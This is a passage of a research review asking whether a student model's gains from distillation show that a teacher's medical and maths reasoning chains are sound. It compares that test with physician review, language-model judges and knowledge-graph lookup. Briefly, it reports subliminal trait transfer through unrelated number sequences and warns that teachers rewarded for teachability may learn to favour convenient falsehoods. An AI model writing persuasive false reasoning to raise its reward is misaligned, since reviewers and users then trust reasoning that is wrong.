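| Qwen3 14B | MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedMCQA | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedBullets5 | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
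| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and MedBullets5 consists of difficult patient cases. The researchers used their MedQA-trained student for both. On MedMCQA, its reasoning steps got much worse and its answers did not improve, so the extra errors are not simply a side effect of higher accuracy.

A separate student was trained for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before training, the model already got nearly everything right, and its short explanations left little room for error. The error rate fell slightly after training, but it rose slightly when every question is counted equally, so training probably changed little.

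They also trained a separate student for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its step error rate rose while its accuracy stayed the same. But on GSM8K the teacher's steps were wrong more often than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%), so the student might have picked up the errors from the teacher. On MedQA, the teacher's steps were wrong much less often than the student's.

Mistral 7B, the real exception, started with the lowest accuracy on MedQA and the highest error rate in its steps, and improved on both. Its steps may have improved less than the error rate suggests, because the judge marked 14.9% of the trained model's steps as uncertain and almost none of the untrained model's. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate after training would be 56.7%, practically the same as before.

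*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) also found that a student's facts can improve. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, one not yet tuned to follow instructions, on about 40,000 medical examples with reasoning chains. GPT-4o compared each step with medical textbooks, and the share that agreed rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. But the steps became less informative. The average score for how much each one raised another model's confidence in the right answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

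That student and Mistral 7B both began with about half or more of their steps wrong, while the four students whose steps got worse on MedQA began with less than a third wrong. The comparison is rough because the judges and training data differed, but a student that knows little medicine may learn more from the teacher's facts and have less knowledge of its own to lose.

### How true chains could teach false statements

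Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause of the extra errors. One plausible explanation is that the student has less medical knowledge than the teacher but learns to imitate the teacher's chains, which are full of specific claims. The student then makes specific claims even on subjects where its knowledge is weak.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism outside medicine. They broke a set of human-written answers into single claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find out which claims its knowledge already covered. They then trained copies of the model on answers that kept only the known claims, only the unknown claims, or an equal mix. When the copies wrote short biographies, outside evidence supported 51.8% of the claims from the copy trained on known claims, 39.1% from the copy trained on unknown claims and 39.5%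 from the copy trained on the mix.

Part of this difference arises because the copy trained on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, presumably those of the people it had the least information about. The copy trained on unknown claims refused 4. These refusals still fit the explanation, since the other copies had learned to answer whether or not they had the information.

Earlier work suggests the same. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models make more false statements as they learn training examples that contain new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of this to new facts interfering with similar ones the model had already stored.

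If this is what happened on MedQA, distillation should do less harm to students with more knowledge and to students whose teacher has only slightly more knowledge than they do. Both predictions hold. The two larger Qwen3 students had smaller increases in error than the 8-billion-parameter one, and the weaker teacher did less harm than DeepSeek-V3.2. Mistral 7B doesn't fit unless its gains in basic knowledge outweighed the harm. If the explanation is right, training on a teacher's chains can make a student's reasoning worse even when every sentence in them is true.

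### The student's chains and the teacher's

The audit shows that a student's answers can improve without its reasoning improving. The distillation test, however, is used to assess the teacher's chains, which here had the lowest error rate of all, at 17.3%. Someone who judged DeepSeek-V3.2 by its student's chains would have thought it almost three times as error-prone as it was. The student's improved accuracy would have given a more favourable and more accurate impression of the teacher.

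The experiment is therefore one case in which fairly sound chains produced a gain. It does not directly show how often unsound chains would also produce one, and the test depends on that rate. The 17.3% also comes from chains that the teacher wrote for the test questions. Nobody audited the chains that the student trained on, which may have been somewhat cleaner because they had all reached the right answer.

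Comparing the two teachers gives a rough check of the distillation test. DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the student's majority-vote accuracy by 9.3 points, and Qwen3-14B by 4.1. If DeepSeek's reasoning chains were also more valid than Qwen's, the test ranked the teachers correctly. Ranking the versions of the student by accuracy would have been misleading, because the more accurate a version was, the more false steps it wrote.

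Jiang and colleagues do not report a step error rate for Qwen3-14B as a teacher, but they audited the same model as a student and found a rate of 31.5% on 500 questions before training. If the chains it produced as a teacher were similar, DeepSeek's had a lower error rate, and the two teachers were ranked correctly. This is only one pair of teachers, and they differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their steps.

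The same estimate raises a problem for the test. The untrained 8-billion-parameter student had a step error rate of 29.7% on a sample of the same size, so the weaker teacher's steps may have been no more accurate than the student's own. The student still gained 4.1 points. Answer filtering, which left only chains with right answers, may not explain this gain. When Kim and colleagues trained a maths student on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 11.6 points when they used correct solutions from a better-trained copy of the same model.

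## What else can make a student improve, or fail to improve?

If a teacher can raise a student's score with reasoning steps no more accurate than the student's own, better reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. Experiments have identified several other causes, some of which can also keep a student from improving even when the teacher's reasoning is sound.

### Chains that suit the student

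*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One set came from a teacher that explored and reconsidered at length, and the other from a different teacher of the same size that wrote short, direct solutions. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of four of the students on five maths tests.

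| Student | Long chains | Short chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

A researcher comparing the two sets would prefer the short chains by 7 points if they used the smallest of these students, but the long chains by 14 points if they used the largest. The result reversed at about the same size among the Llama students. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to learn from long chains, because the gap between short and long chains was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths.

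The match between chain and student also helps explain why strong models can be poor teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired 11 teachers with 5 students on 5,000 maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on the paper's tests and brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to 47.3%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 82.5% but brought the same student to 52.0%. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and this student's score works out at about 0.05, practically no relationship. For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, it is about 0.5.

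Yang and colleagues looked for a better predictor in the probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's text before training. The surprisal of a token is $-\log P$, the amount it adds to the training loss. Its rank is 1 if it was the student's first choice, 2 if it was the second, and so on. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, divides one by the other over a whole chain:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log P(t_k)}$$

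A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's second choice adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, while a token with a probability of 0.001 that is its fiftieth choice adds 50 and 6.9. The ratio is therefore low for chains that the student would not have written but whose tokens it ranked highly. The ratio predicted the order of the results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the five students.

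The calculation involves no answer key or fact-checking, so the ratio will hardly distinguish "ferritin falls" from "ferritin rises" if the student gives the two wordings similar probabilities. All 11 teachers were competent at maths, so their reasoning chains may have differed more in style than in correctness. The correlation might have been weaker if some teachers had been badly wrong.

Chandra and colleagues tried to change the style of solutions while keeping their content. They had a larger Gemma model paraphrase human solutions to competition problems, with instructions to preserve correctness and add no details. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 17% after training on the originals and 20% after training on the paraphrases. A 9-billion-parameter student went from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached after training on correct solutions written by the larger model. If the paraphrases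 added nothing of substance, the change in wording alone produced these gains.

Another experiment mixed the larger model's correct chains with chains that the model had deliberately filled with invented formulas and false lemmas. The experiment also recorded the student's loss at the start of training, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the student. The table shows the 2-billion-parameter student's best accuracy during training, in per cent.

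| Training chains | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model-written, all with right answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% thoroughly false | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% thoroughly false | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% thoroughly false | 12 | 0.58 |
| All thoroughly false | 8 | 0.59 |

The five model-written sets were about equally predictable to the student, and among them accuracy fell steadily as the share of false chains rose. This is good evidence that a student's accuracy can reveal grossly false reasoning when all the chains come from one source. It was not a reliable guide between sources, since the student did slightly better with the set in which a quarter of the chains were nonsense than with the correct human solutions. The false chains also ended in wrong answers, so the experiment does not cover flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer and therefore passes answer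 filtering.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared two sources of reasoning chains for the same coding answers. The student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the teacher was Claude Fable 5. One copy of the student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers with their original chains. For another copy, a Qwen model that could see each answer wrote a new chain leading to it, in the style of the Qwen family. The new chains raised the final score from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another.

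The first of these gains is six problems out of 164, from one training run. The student trained on the original chains dropped to 33.5% on that test partway through training and then recovered, so stopping at a different point would have produced a very different gain. The lead on the second test is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint. Wang, who offers chains of this kind through an API, attributes the lead to familiar style but acknowledges that the two kinds of chain differed in other ways. A judge rated how closely the new chains resembled genuine Qwen reasoning, but nobody rated whether they were correct.

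### Length, format and training recipe

Longer chains give a student more text to learn from and teach it to write more before answering, which gives it more computation at test time. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested the effect of shortening the chains. Two large teachers each produced about 283,000 chains with right answers, most of them for medical questions. Two other models, instructed to keep the essential steps, then shortened the chains to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length.

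Students trained on the full chains did best in every comparison. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with LoRA scored 78.1% after training on answers alone, 86.2% after training on one teacher's full chains, and 83.0% and 81.5% after training on the two shortened versions. Shortening the chains therefore removed about 40% to 60% of the gain. Leaving out steps does not make the remaining ones false, although it can weaken the support for the conclusion. A researcher who judged the chains by these students' scores would probably underrate the reasoning in the short ones.

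To check whether only the amount of text mattered, Griot and colleagues also trained students on the original chains cut off at the same length as the shortened ones. These students usually did no better than those trained on the shortened chains, and sometimes did much worse, so content mattered too. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of content and length, because students trained on the full chains also wrote far more before answering.

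The same study shows how a faulty baseline can inflate a gain. When the researchers updated all of the Qwen student's weights instead of using LoRA, the copy trained on answers alone scored only 55.0%. It no longer ended its responses properly, and 99.9% of them hit the length limit. The copy trained on full chains scored 86.6%, almost the same as with LoRA. The same chains therefore produced a student gain over answers alone of 8.1 points with LoRA and 31.6 with full fine-tuning. Most of the larger gain comes from the answers-only copy's failure to end its responses.

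Small changes to the training procedure can also improve a student. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained three small students on reasoning chains for multiple-choice questions. The students averaged 52.5% accuracy with ordinary distillation. The average rose to 55.1% when each round of training instead used 1,024 randomly drawn chains plus 256 examples that consisted of a single answer letter. This 2.6-point rise is as large as the average gains that Gao and colleagues attributed to Med-CoReasoner's reasoning.

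### Ability the student already had

A model may know enough to answer a question and still fail because it does not use what it knows. Training can correct this without supplying outside reasoning. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in medicine with AlphaMed, a model trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

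For each multiple-choice question, the model wrote eight responses. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training procedure then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the eight responses are right, each right one gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model trains only on its own chains, and the reward depends only on the answer in each.

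After training on 19,178 questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 58.7% to 76.2% on MedQA and from 13.0% to 22.1% on the much harder MedXpert. The same model had reached 68% on MedQA with the MedReason chains and 70% with the rival chains from HuatuoGPT-o1. The training questions and methods differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the techniques, but it does show that a medical model can gain 17 points on MedQA without a teacher's reasoning.

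Some of the gains required hardly any new knowledge. Liu and colleagues sorted the training questions by how many times out of five the untrained model got them right. Training only on the questions it got right all five times was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpert. They take this as a warning that a high benchmark score "may not reflect genuine reasoning ability". If a distillation test compares the student with its untrained version, some of the student's gain could also require hardly any new knowledge, whatever the teacher wrote.

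### Filters and repeated questions

Researchers often filter chains to improve them. The evidence that this helps is mixed, although a better student seems to confirm that the filter worked. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of building a training set and found no answer filter that helped significantly. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower.

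In MedReason, filtering appeared to help. Discarding the chains from which GPT-4o could not reach the right answer raised a Llama student's average on six tests from 53.9% to 55.0%. Wu and colleagues credit the quality of the remaining chains, but the filter also changed the mix of questions. It removed half of the chains for PubMedQA, a set of research questions, and reduced their share of the training data from 45% to 32%. A program had generated the PubMedQA training questions from article abstracts, and AlphaMed's average accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues added some of them to its training data. The MedReason student might therefore have improved because it saw fewer of these questions, even if the filter had not improved the quality of the reasoning.

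A student can also improve because its training data includes test questions. Wu and colleagues took 666 of their training chains from MedXpert questions and 57 from Humanity's Last Exam, and write that they reserved the other questions for testing. BrainHealthAI, which trained a medical model on data that included MedReason, nonetheless reports considerable overlap with test questions and traces it to MedReason. It matched training examples to 30 of the 103 medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 35 of the 308 in MedBullets, but only 1 of the 1,273 in MedQA. It is unclear why the two accounts differ, though the test sets may not be identical.

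If the original experiment had a similar overlap, it could matter a great deal. The Mistral student's large rise on Humanity's Last Exam amounted to about 10 questions, fewer than the 30 that BrainHealthAI flagged. Without that exam and the two versions of MedBullets, the advantage of the MedReason chains over the rival ones shrinks from 1.3 to 0.3 points for the Llama student and from 2.6 to 1.6 for the Mistral student. The excluded tests are among the hardest, though, so some of the lost advantage could reflect a real benefit on hard questions.

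### Signals hidden in the text

The explanations so far involve things that a careful reader could find in the training set. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a kind of transfer that such a reader would miss. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, none of which referred to owls. Then they trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

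The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The likely reason is that two copies of the same model store information in the same way. Training the student copy to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, moves its weights toward the teacher's, so it also picks up the teacher's other traits.

In principle, a student could acquire some of its teacher's ability this way regardless of what the chains contain. This explanation is easy to dismiss for Med-CoReasoner, because its teacher was an OpenAI model and its students came from Google and Alibaba. It is harder to dismiss when one Qwen model teaches another, as in *TraceForge* and the large maths experiment with wrong chains. Even there, models from the same family often have different base models, and a shared writing style could also explain the results.

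### Sound chains that teach badly

A student's failure to improve is also weak evidence that the reasoning is invalid. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to rewrite reasoning chains so that they would be bad for training but still useful to people. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the chains so that competitors can't distil them, and this rewriting would let customers read a version of them.

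It makes two changes. First, it removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which add little information about the problem. A student usually gives these words a low probability, and low-probability tokens cause the largest adjustments during training, so removing them changes what the student learns. Second, it moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. The ferritin chain would begin with "The diagnosis is iron deficiency anaemia" and then give the reasons. A doctor could follow it just as easily, but a student that learns this order has to state the conclusion before writing any of the working that would help it reach that conclusion.

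In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten reasoning chains to be about as informative as the originals. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten chains scored 46.9% on a 30-problem maths competition, down from 54.2% with the originals. The difference is only about two problems, but Ding and colleagues also report losses for smaller students and on coding and science tests. The rewriting preserves most of the content, so the lower scores reflect the order and style of the chains more than their truth.

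Whether a student counts as having failed sometimes depends on the test. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The student trained on its own reasoning chains that had reached the right answer. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent on MuSiQue and on 2Wiki, a similar test that it did not train on.

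| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Its own chains with right answers | 42.6 | 52.1 |

A student trained on the chains scored 13.6 points lower on MuSiQue than one trained on answers alone, but 4.2 points higher on 2Wiki. Training on answers seems to have taught the student habits that suit MuSiQue and do not carry over to 2Wiki. The comparison is imperfect because the chains covered only questions that the student could already answer.

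False negatives also make successes less informative. In the earlier calculation, sound chains produced a gain nine times out of ten. Suppose that poor fit, awkward order and unsuitable tests reduce this to six times out of ten, and that unsound chains produce a gain five times out of ten. A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the chains are sound would then move only to 55% after a gain and to 44% after a failure.

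### When teachability becomes the goal

In all of these experiments, the student's performance served as a measurement. Some recent methods also use it to shape what the teacher writes. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of the Japanese company Sakana AI give a teacher model a question and its solution, and train it to write an explanation that connects them. The teacher's reward rises with the probability that a student model gives to the solution after reading the explanation. A second part of the reward favours explanations whose steps the student would be likely to produce without knowing the solution.

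Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to selection. A larger model revises the student's attempts, and a frozen copy of the student reads each version $R$ alongside the question $Q$ and the evidence $E$. Among the versions that lead this reader to the right answer $Y$, the method keeps the one that makes the answer most probable:

$$R^\star = \arg\max_R \; P(Y \mid Q, E, R)$$

Training on these chains brought the student to 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2Wiki. Both scores were higher than with training on answers alone. Two methods that select chains by how well they suit the student did less well. Selecting chains by rank-surprisal ratio gave 56.8% on MuSiQue, and the method from *LARK* (2026), which estimates how readily a student will learn from a chain, gave 53.9%.

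Truth affects this kind of selection only if true chains make the right answer more probable. Suppose one chain about the anaemia patient correctly explains that low ferritin means empty iron stores, and the student then gives "iron deficiency" a probability of 0.80. Another chain falsely states that tiredness in a woman with heavy periods always means iron deficiency. Because this claim leads directly to the answer, the student gives it a probability of 0.95, and the method would keep the second chain.

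Choosing the most teachable chain will still raise the average truth a little if truth and teachability are even slightly positively correlated. With four candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, the best one is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for teachability. If the correlation with truth is 0.2, the chosen chain will on average be only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean for truth. If the correlation is negative, because convenient falsehoods teach the answer faster, selection will favour falsehoods. Reinforcement learning carries a greater risk than choosing among four drafts, because training can keep pushing the teacher towards whatever raises the reward.

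Measuring the effect would mean counting the false steps in the candidate chains and in the chosen ones. The accuracy figures above do not provide this count. Li and colleagues evaluate their chains by the student's performance and caution that recovering the answer "does not by itself establish stepwise correctness".

MedReason's filter also checked whether a model could get the right answer from the chain, and an example from Wu and colleagues suggests what such a check can miss. Their best student had to choose an additional drug for a woman with diabetes who vomited after meals. It correctly chose dapagliflozin, and they label its reasoning accurate, but the chain puts three drugs in the wrong class. It describes dapagliflozin as a DPP-4 inhibitor (it is an SGLT2 inhibitor), sitagliptin as a GLP-1 receptor agonist (it is a DPP-4 inhibitor) and semaglutide as a GLP-1 receptor blocker (it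 activates the receptor). The rival model, HuatuoGPT-o1, put all three in the right class but chose the wrong drug, so a filter that checked only for the right answer would keep the student's chain and discard HuatuoGPT-o1's.

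## How does the test compare with checking the steps directly?

Someone who knows diabetes drugs would quickly see that the chain about dapagliflozin puts three of them in the wrong class. If that chain went into a training set, the mistake would not be detectable from the student's score. Direct methods look for such mistakes in the steps. Another indirect method uses less compute because it gives a chain to another model without training it, then checks that model's answer.

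| Method | What it measures | Does it point to a false step? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician review | Truth, support or any other chosen quality | Yes | Hours of expert time |
| Language-model judge with an expert's solution | How many of the expert's steps the chain contains | It shows missing steps but can overlook extra false ones | An expert-written solution to each question |
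| Language-model judge alone | The judge's opinion of the steps | Yes, if the judge is good enough | Computing time |
| Lookup in a knowledge graph or guideline | Agreement with recorded facts | Yes, if the source covers the fact | A suitable source |
| Giving the chain to another model | The chain's effect on that model's answer | No | An answer key |
| Distillation test | The whole set's effect on a student's answers | No | Training runs and an answer key |

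### How far physicians agree

Physicians do not always agree about what counts as an error. The two clinicians who checked 450 steps for Jiang and colleagues gave the same label to 82% of them.

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had 12 physicians grade 840 texts written by language models, including summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes. The physicians listed each text's errors and graded its risk from 1 (none) to 4 (high). For each of six tasks, several physicians graded the same 15 texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.848 overall, ranging from 0.560 for patients' questions condensed into one sentence to 0.943 for the translations.

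Agreement on reasoning chains might well be lower. The researchers told the models to put errors of varying severity into the texts, and it is easier to agree about a dangerous error than a subtle one. Most of the tasks also involved comparing a text with its source, whereas a reasoning chain relies on general medical knowledge. The closest task, answering patients' questions about medicines, had no source text. Its α was 0.904, but this was based on only 15 answers.

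### Judges with an expert's solution

A language model can do much of the checking if it has a physician's solution to compare with. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians worked out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their reasoning. For every expert step, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the chain supported it. The score for a chain is

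$$R = \frac{\text{expert steps that the chain supports}}{\text{all expert steps}}$$

Medical professionals scored the chains the same way, by counting how many necessary steps each contained. The researchers also ran the judge without the expert steps, so it had to estimate which steps were necessary.

| Judge | Correlation with experts' scores, range over the 12 models | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's τ) |
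|---|---|---|
| With expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. A τ of 0.88 means that the judge with expert steps put about 62 of those pairs in the same order as the experts did. The judge without expert steps matched the experts on about 35, hardly better than chance. It also scored the models much too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from the experts.

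Expert scoring took 3,708 minutes, or about 7.4 minutes per question if that total covers each of the 500 questions once. The judge with expert steps took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, but those figures don't include the time physicians spent writing the solutions. A training set like MMed-Reason, with 24,468 questions, would need a solution for each one, so in practice researchers could write them only for a sample.

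The score is also an incomplete test of validity, because it measures how much of the expert's reasoning a chain contains, and false statements that match no expert step do not lower it. Adding "thalassaemia never causes small red cells" to the anaemia chain, for example, would leave the score unchanged. The experts' own scores also ignore such statements, so the correlation of 0.87 shows agreement about completeness more than about truth.

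MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score from the experts, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. On average, the correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores was only 0.44. This may be partly because a chain can cover most of the necessary steps and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The judge also made mistakes on individual steps. According to the experts, about 15% of the steps it credited were absent, and it missed about 16% of the steps the experts found. In one case, it credited an idea that the chain had considered and then rejected.

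### Judges without a reference

The poor result without expert steps comes from one small judge, and other judges do better. Kimi-K2.6, the judge used by Jiang and colleagues, had the correct answer but no expert solution, and it still found a rise in errors close to the one the clinicians found.

Training can also improve a judge. In a method called MedVAL, Aali and colleagues had one model write accurate and deliberately damaged versions of medical texts, and another estimate the damage. They trained five models as judges on the examples where the estimate matched the intended damage, without using physicians' labels. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of the 12 physicians.

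The researchers report the F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. After training, the five judges' average score for sorting texts into safe and unsafe rose from 66% to 83%. Most of that rise came from one small Llama model, which went from 15% to 81%. Without it, the average rose from 79% to 83%. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, improved at assigning the four risk grades (from 54.5% to 58.7%) but missed 21% of unsafe texts, up from 17% before training. On the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, they found GPT-4o no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 5 points.

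MedVAL was built to compare a text with its source, so these figures may not apply to reasoning chains. A judge can catch a diagnosis added to a summary by checking the report, but rejecting the backwards ferritin rule requires knowledge of how ferritin behaves.

A well-written chain can also make errors harder to notice. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition maths problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they could also read the model's reasoning. The gap is four judgments out of 152, so the reasoning made little difference either way.

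Larger tests with three language-model judges gave a clearer result. The researchers took wrong answers to school maths problems that a judge had accepted when it saw only the answer. When the judge could also read the reasoning of an early version of the model Tulu 3.1, it caught 72% of these errors. After further training taught Tulu to write responses people prefer, the judge caught only 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the later version's reasoning sounded more convincing even when it was wrong. Across seven models, the most accurate ones also tended to write the reasoning least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Since teachers in distillation are usually strong models, their errors may be among the hardest for a judge to catch.

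### Looking up the facts

Good writing is less likely to affect the result of a knowledge graph lookup. A program could reduce step 3 of the anaemia chain to "iron depletion raises ferritin", find the opposite relation in the graph and flag the step. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) mention this approach alongside formal verification, in which an automated prover checks whether the steps are logically consistent. The graph can show that a premise is false, but not whether true premises support the conclusion. A prover can check the logic, but it would accept a consistent argument built on the false claim about ferritin.

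A lookup also depends on what its source records. If the graph contains only "iron deficiency lowers ferritin", the program might wrongly flag a correct remark that inflammation can keep ferritin normal in a deficient patient. Guidelines and textbooks describe such exceptions, but a model has to interpret their prose, as GPT-4o did in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, and its errors could still affect the result. Even when a graph is used to correct chains, as in MedCoach, a physician has to read the corrected passages to tell how many of the corrections are right.

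### Giving the chain to another model

Researchers can also test a chain by putting it in another model's prompt. This requires no training and gives a result for each chain. Aggarwal and colleagues call one such measure reusability. They take the questions that the writer of the chains answered correctly. If the reader model fails a question by itself, it receives the chain, and the researchers check whether its answer becomes right. If it succeeds by itself, it receives a corrupted version, and they check whether its answer becomes wrong. Then

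$$\text{reusability} = 100 \times \frac{\text{answers corrected} + \text{answers spoiled}}{\text{questions the writer answered correctly}}$$

A writer therefore scores higher if its corrupted chains mislead the reader. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures persuasiveness, which makes it unsuitable as a test of validity.

A later version of their paper reports the two effects separately, for four writers and seven readers. Correct chains fixed 64% to 74% of the readers' errors, depending on the question set, and corrupted chains made 28% to 49% of their right answers wrong. Rankings of the writers by how many errors their chains fixed were barely correlated across readers (τ = 0.13). A researcher using this test to compare two teachers could easily get the opposite result with a different reader.

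In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tried a similar test on 100 medical questions that require a calculation from a patient's notes. They first had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning chains. The five models gave matching answers 25% of the time at baseline and up to 66% when they read the same chain, though some of the matching answers were wrong.

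The models' accuracy averaged 32% with their own chains, 39% with chains from GPT-OSS-20B and 23% with chains from the smallest model, so this test can distinguish a good source of chains from a poor one, at least when the gap is large. Agreement among the models is a worse guide. When Pal and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, agreement among the models reading its chains rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy went from 30% to 29%.

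Chains help readers partly because most of them state the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each chain into ten parts and gave readers increasingly long portions from the beginning. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first right answers on competition maths problems came only once the chain had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broader knowledge, 64.4% came before the chain stated the answer, and Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to what the readers already knew.

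When readers could continue reasoning from a partial chain, 88% of their first right answers in maths came before the chain had stated the answer. Partial chains can therefore help readers reason. But even this test may not expose a false step. A reader given the anaemia chain could reach iron deficiency from the first two steps and ignore the claim about ferritin in the third.

### One number for thousands of chains

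Distillation gives even less detail. If a student trained on 24,468 chains scores 2 points lower than expected, the score doesn't show whether many chains contain small errors or a few hundred are nonsense. A researcher could remove some chains and retrain the student to see whether it improves, but removing a hundred bad chains would probably make no visible difference, because a score of 75% on the 1,273 MedQA test questions has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Aggarwal and colleagues note that a large training set dilutes a single flawed chain. This protects the student, but it also keeps the flaw from showing in the student's score.

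Reading a sample of the chains tests their validity more directly than distillation does. At 7.4 minutes each, a physician could read 200 randomly chosen chains in about 25 hours, though long chains that backtrack would take more time. This would produce a list of false steps and an estimate of the share of chains containing one, accurate to within about 7 percentage points apart from the physician's own mistakes. For judging validity, this seems a better use of time than a training run.

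The distillation test is more useful than checking the steps directly when no suitable expert is available, or when the goal is to train a better student model. Its result can also be affected by qualities that matter for learning but that a reviewer would have no reason to mark, such as whether the steps come in an order the student can follow.

### The missing validation study

The best way to validate the distillation test would be to collect chains from many sources, have experts rate the validity of each chain, train a student on each source's chains, and check whether the sources rank in the same order by expert rating and by student performance. A search turned up no study that does this, although one may exist.

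The closest comparison is the maths experiment by Yang and colleagues, which had 11 teachers and 5 students. It used a language model instead of experts to rate the chains. The table shows how strongly four properties of the chains correlated with the students' scores, averaged over the students. The paper omits the signs of the correlations.

| Property of a teacher's chains | Average rank correlation with students' scores |
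|---|---|
| Quality according to a language-model judge | 0.52 |
| Share of right final answers | 0.33 |
| Length | 0.53 |
| Quality score based on word frequencies | 0.65 |

The judge's ratings predicted the students' scores about as well as length did, and less well than a score based on word frequencies. With 11 teachers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the correlation between the judge's ratings and the scores was lower than that for every student.

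A second experiment in the same paper is more encouraging. The researchers had 33 chains for each problem. Choosing the one the judge rated best improved all five students by 3.2 to 6.1 points over choosing at random. Choosing by word frequencies improved them by 2.1 to 5.9 points, so the judge may have been rewarding much the same style.

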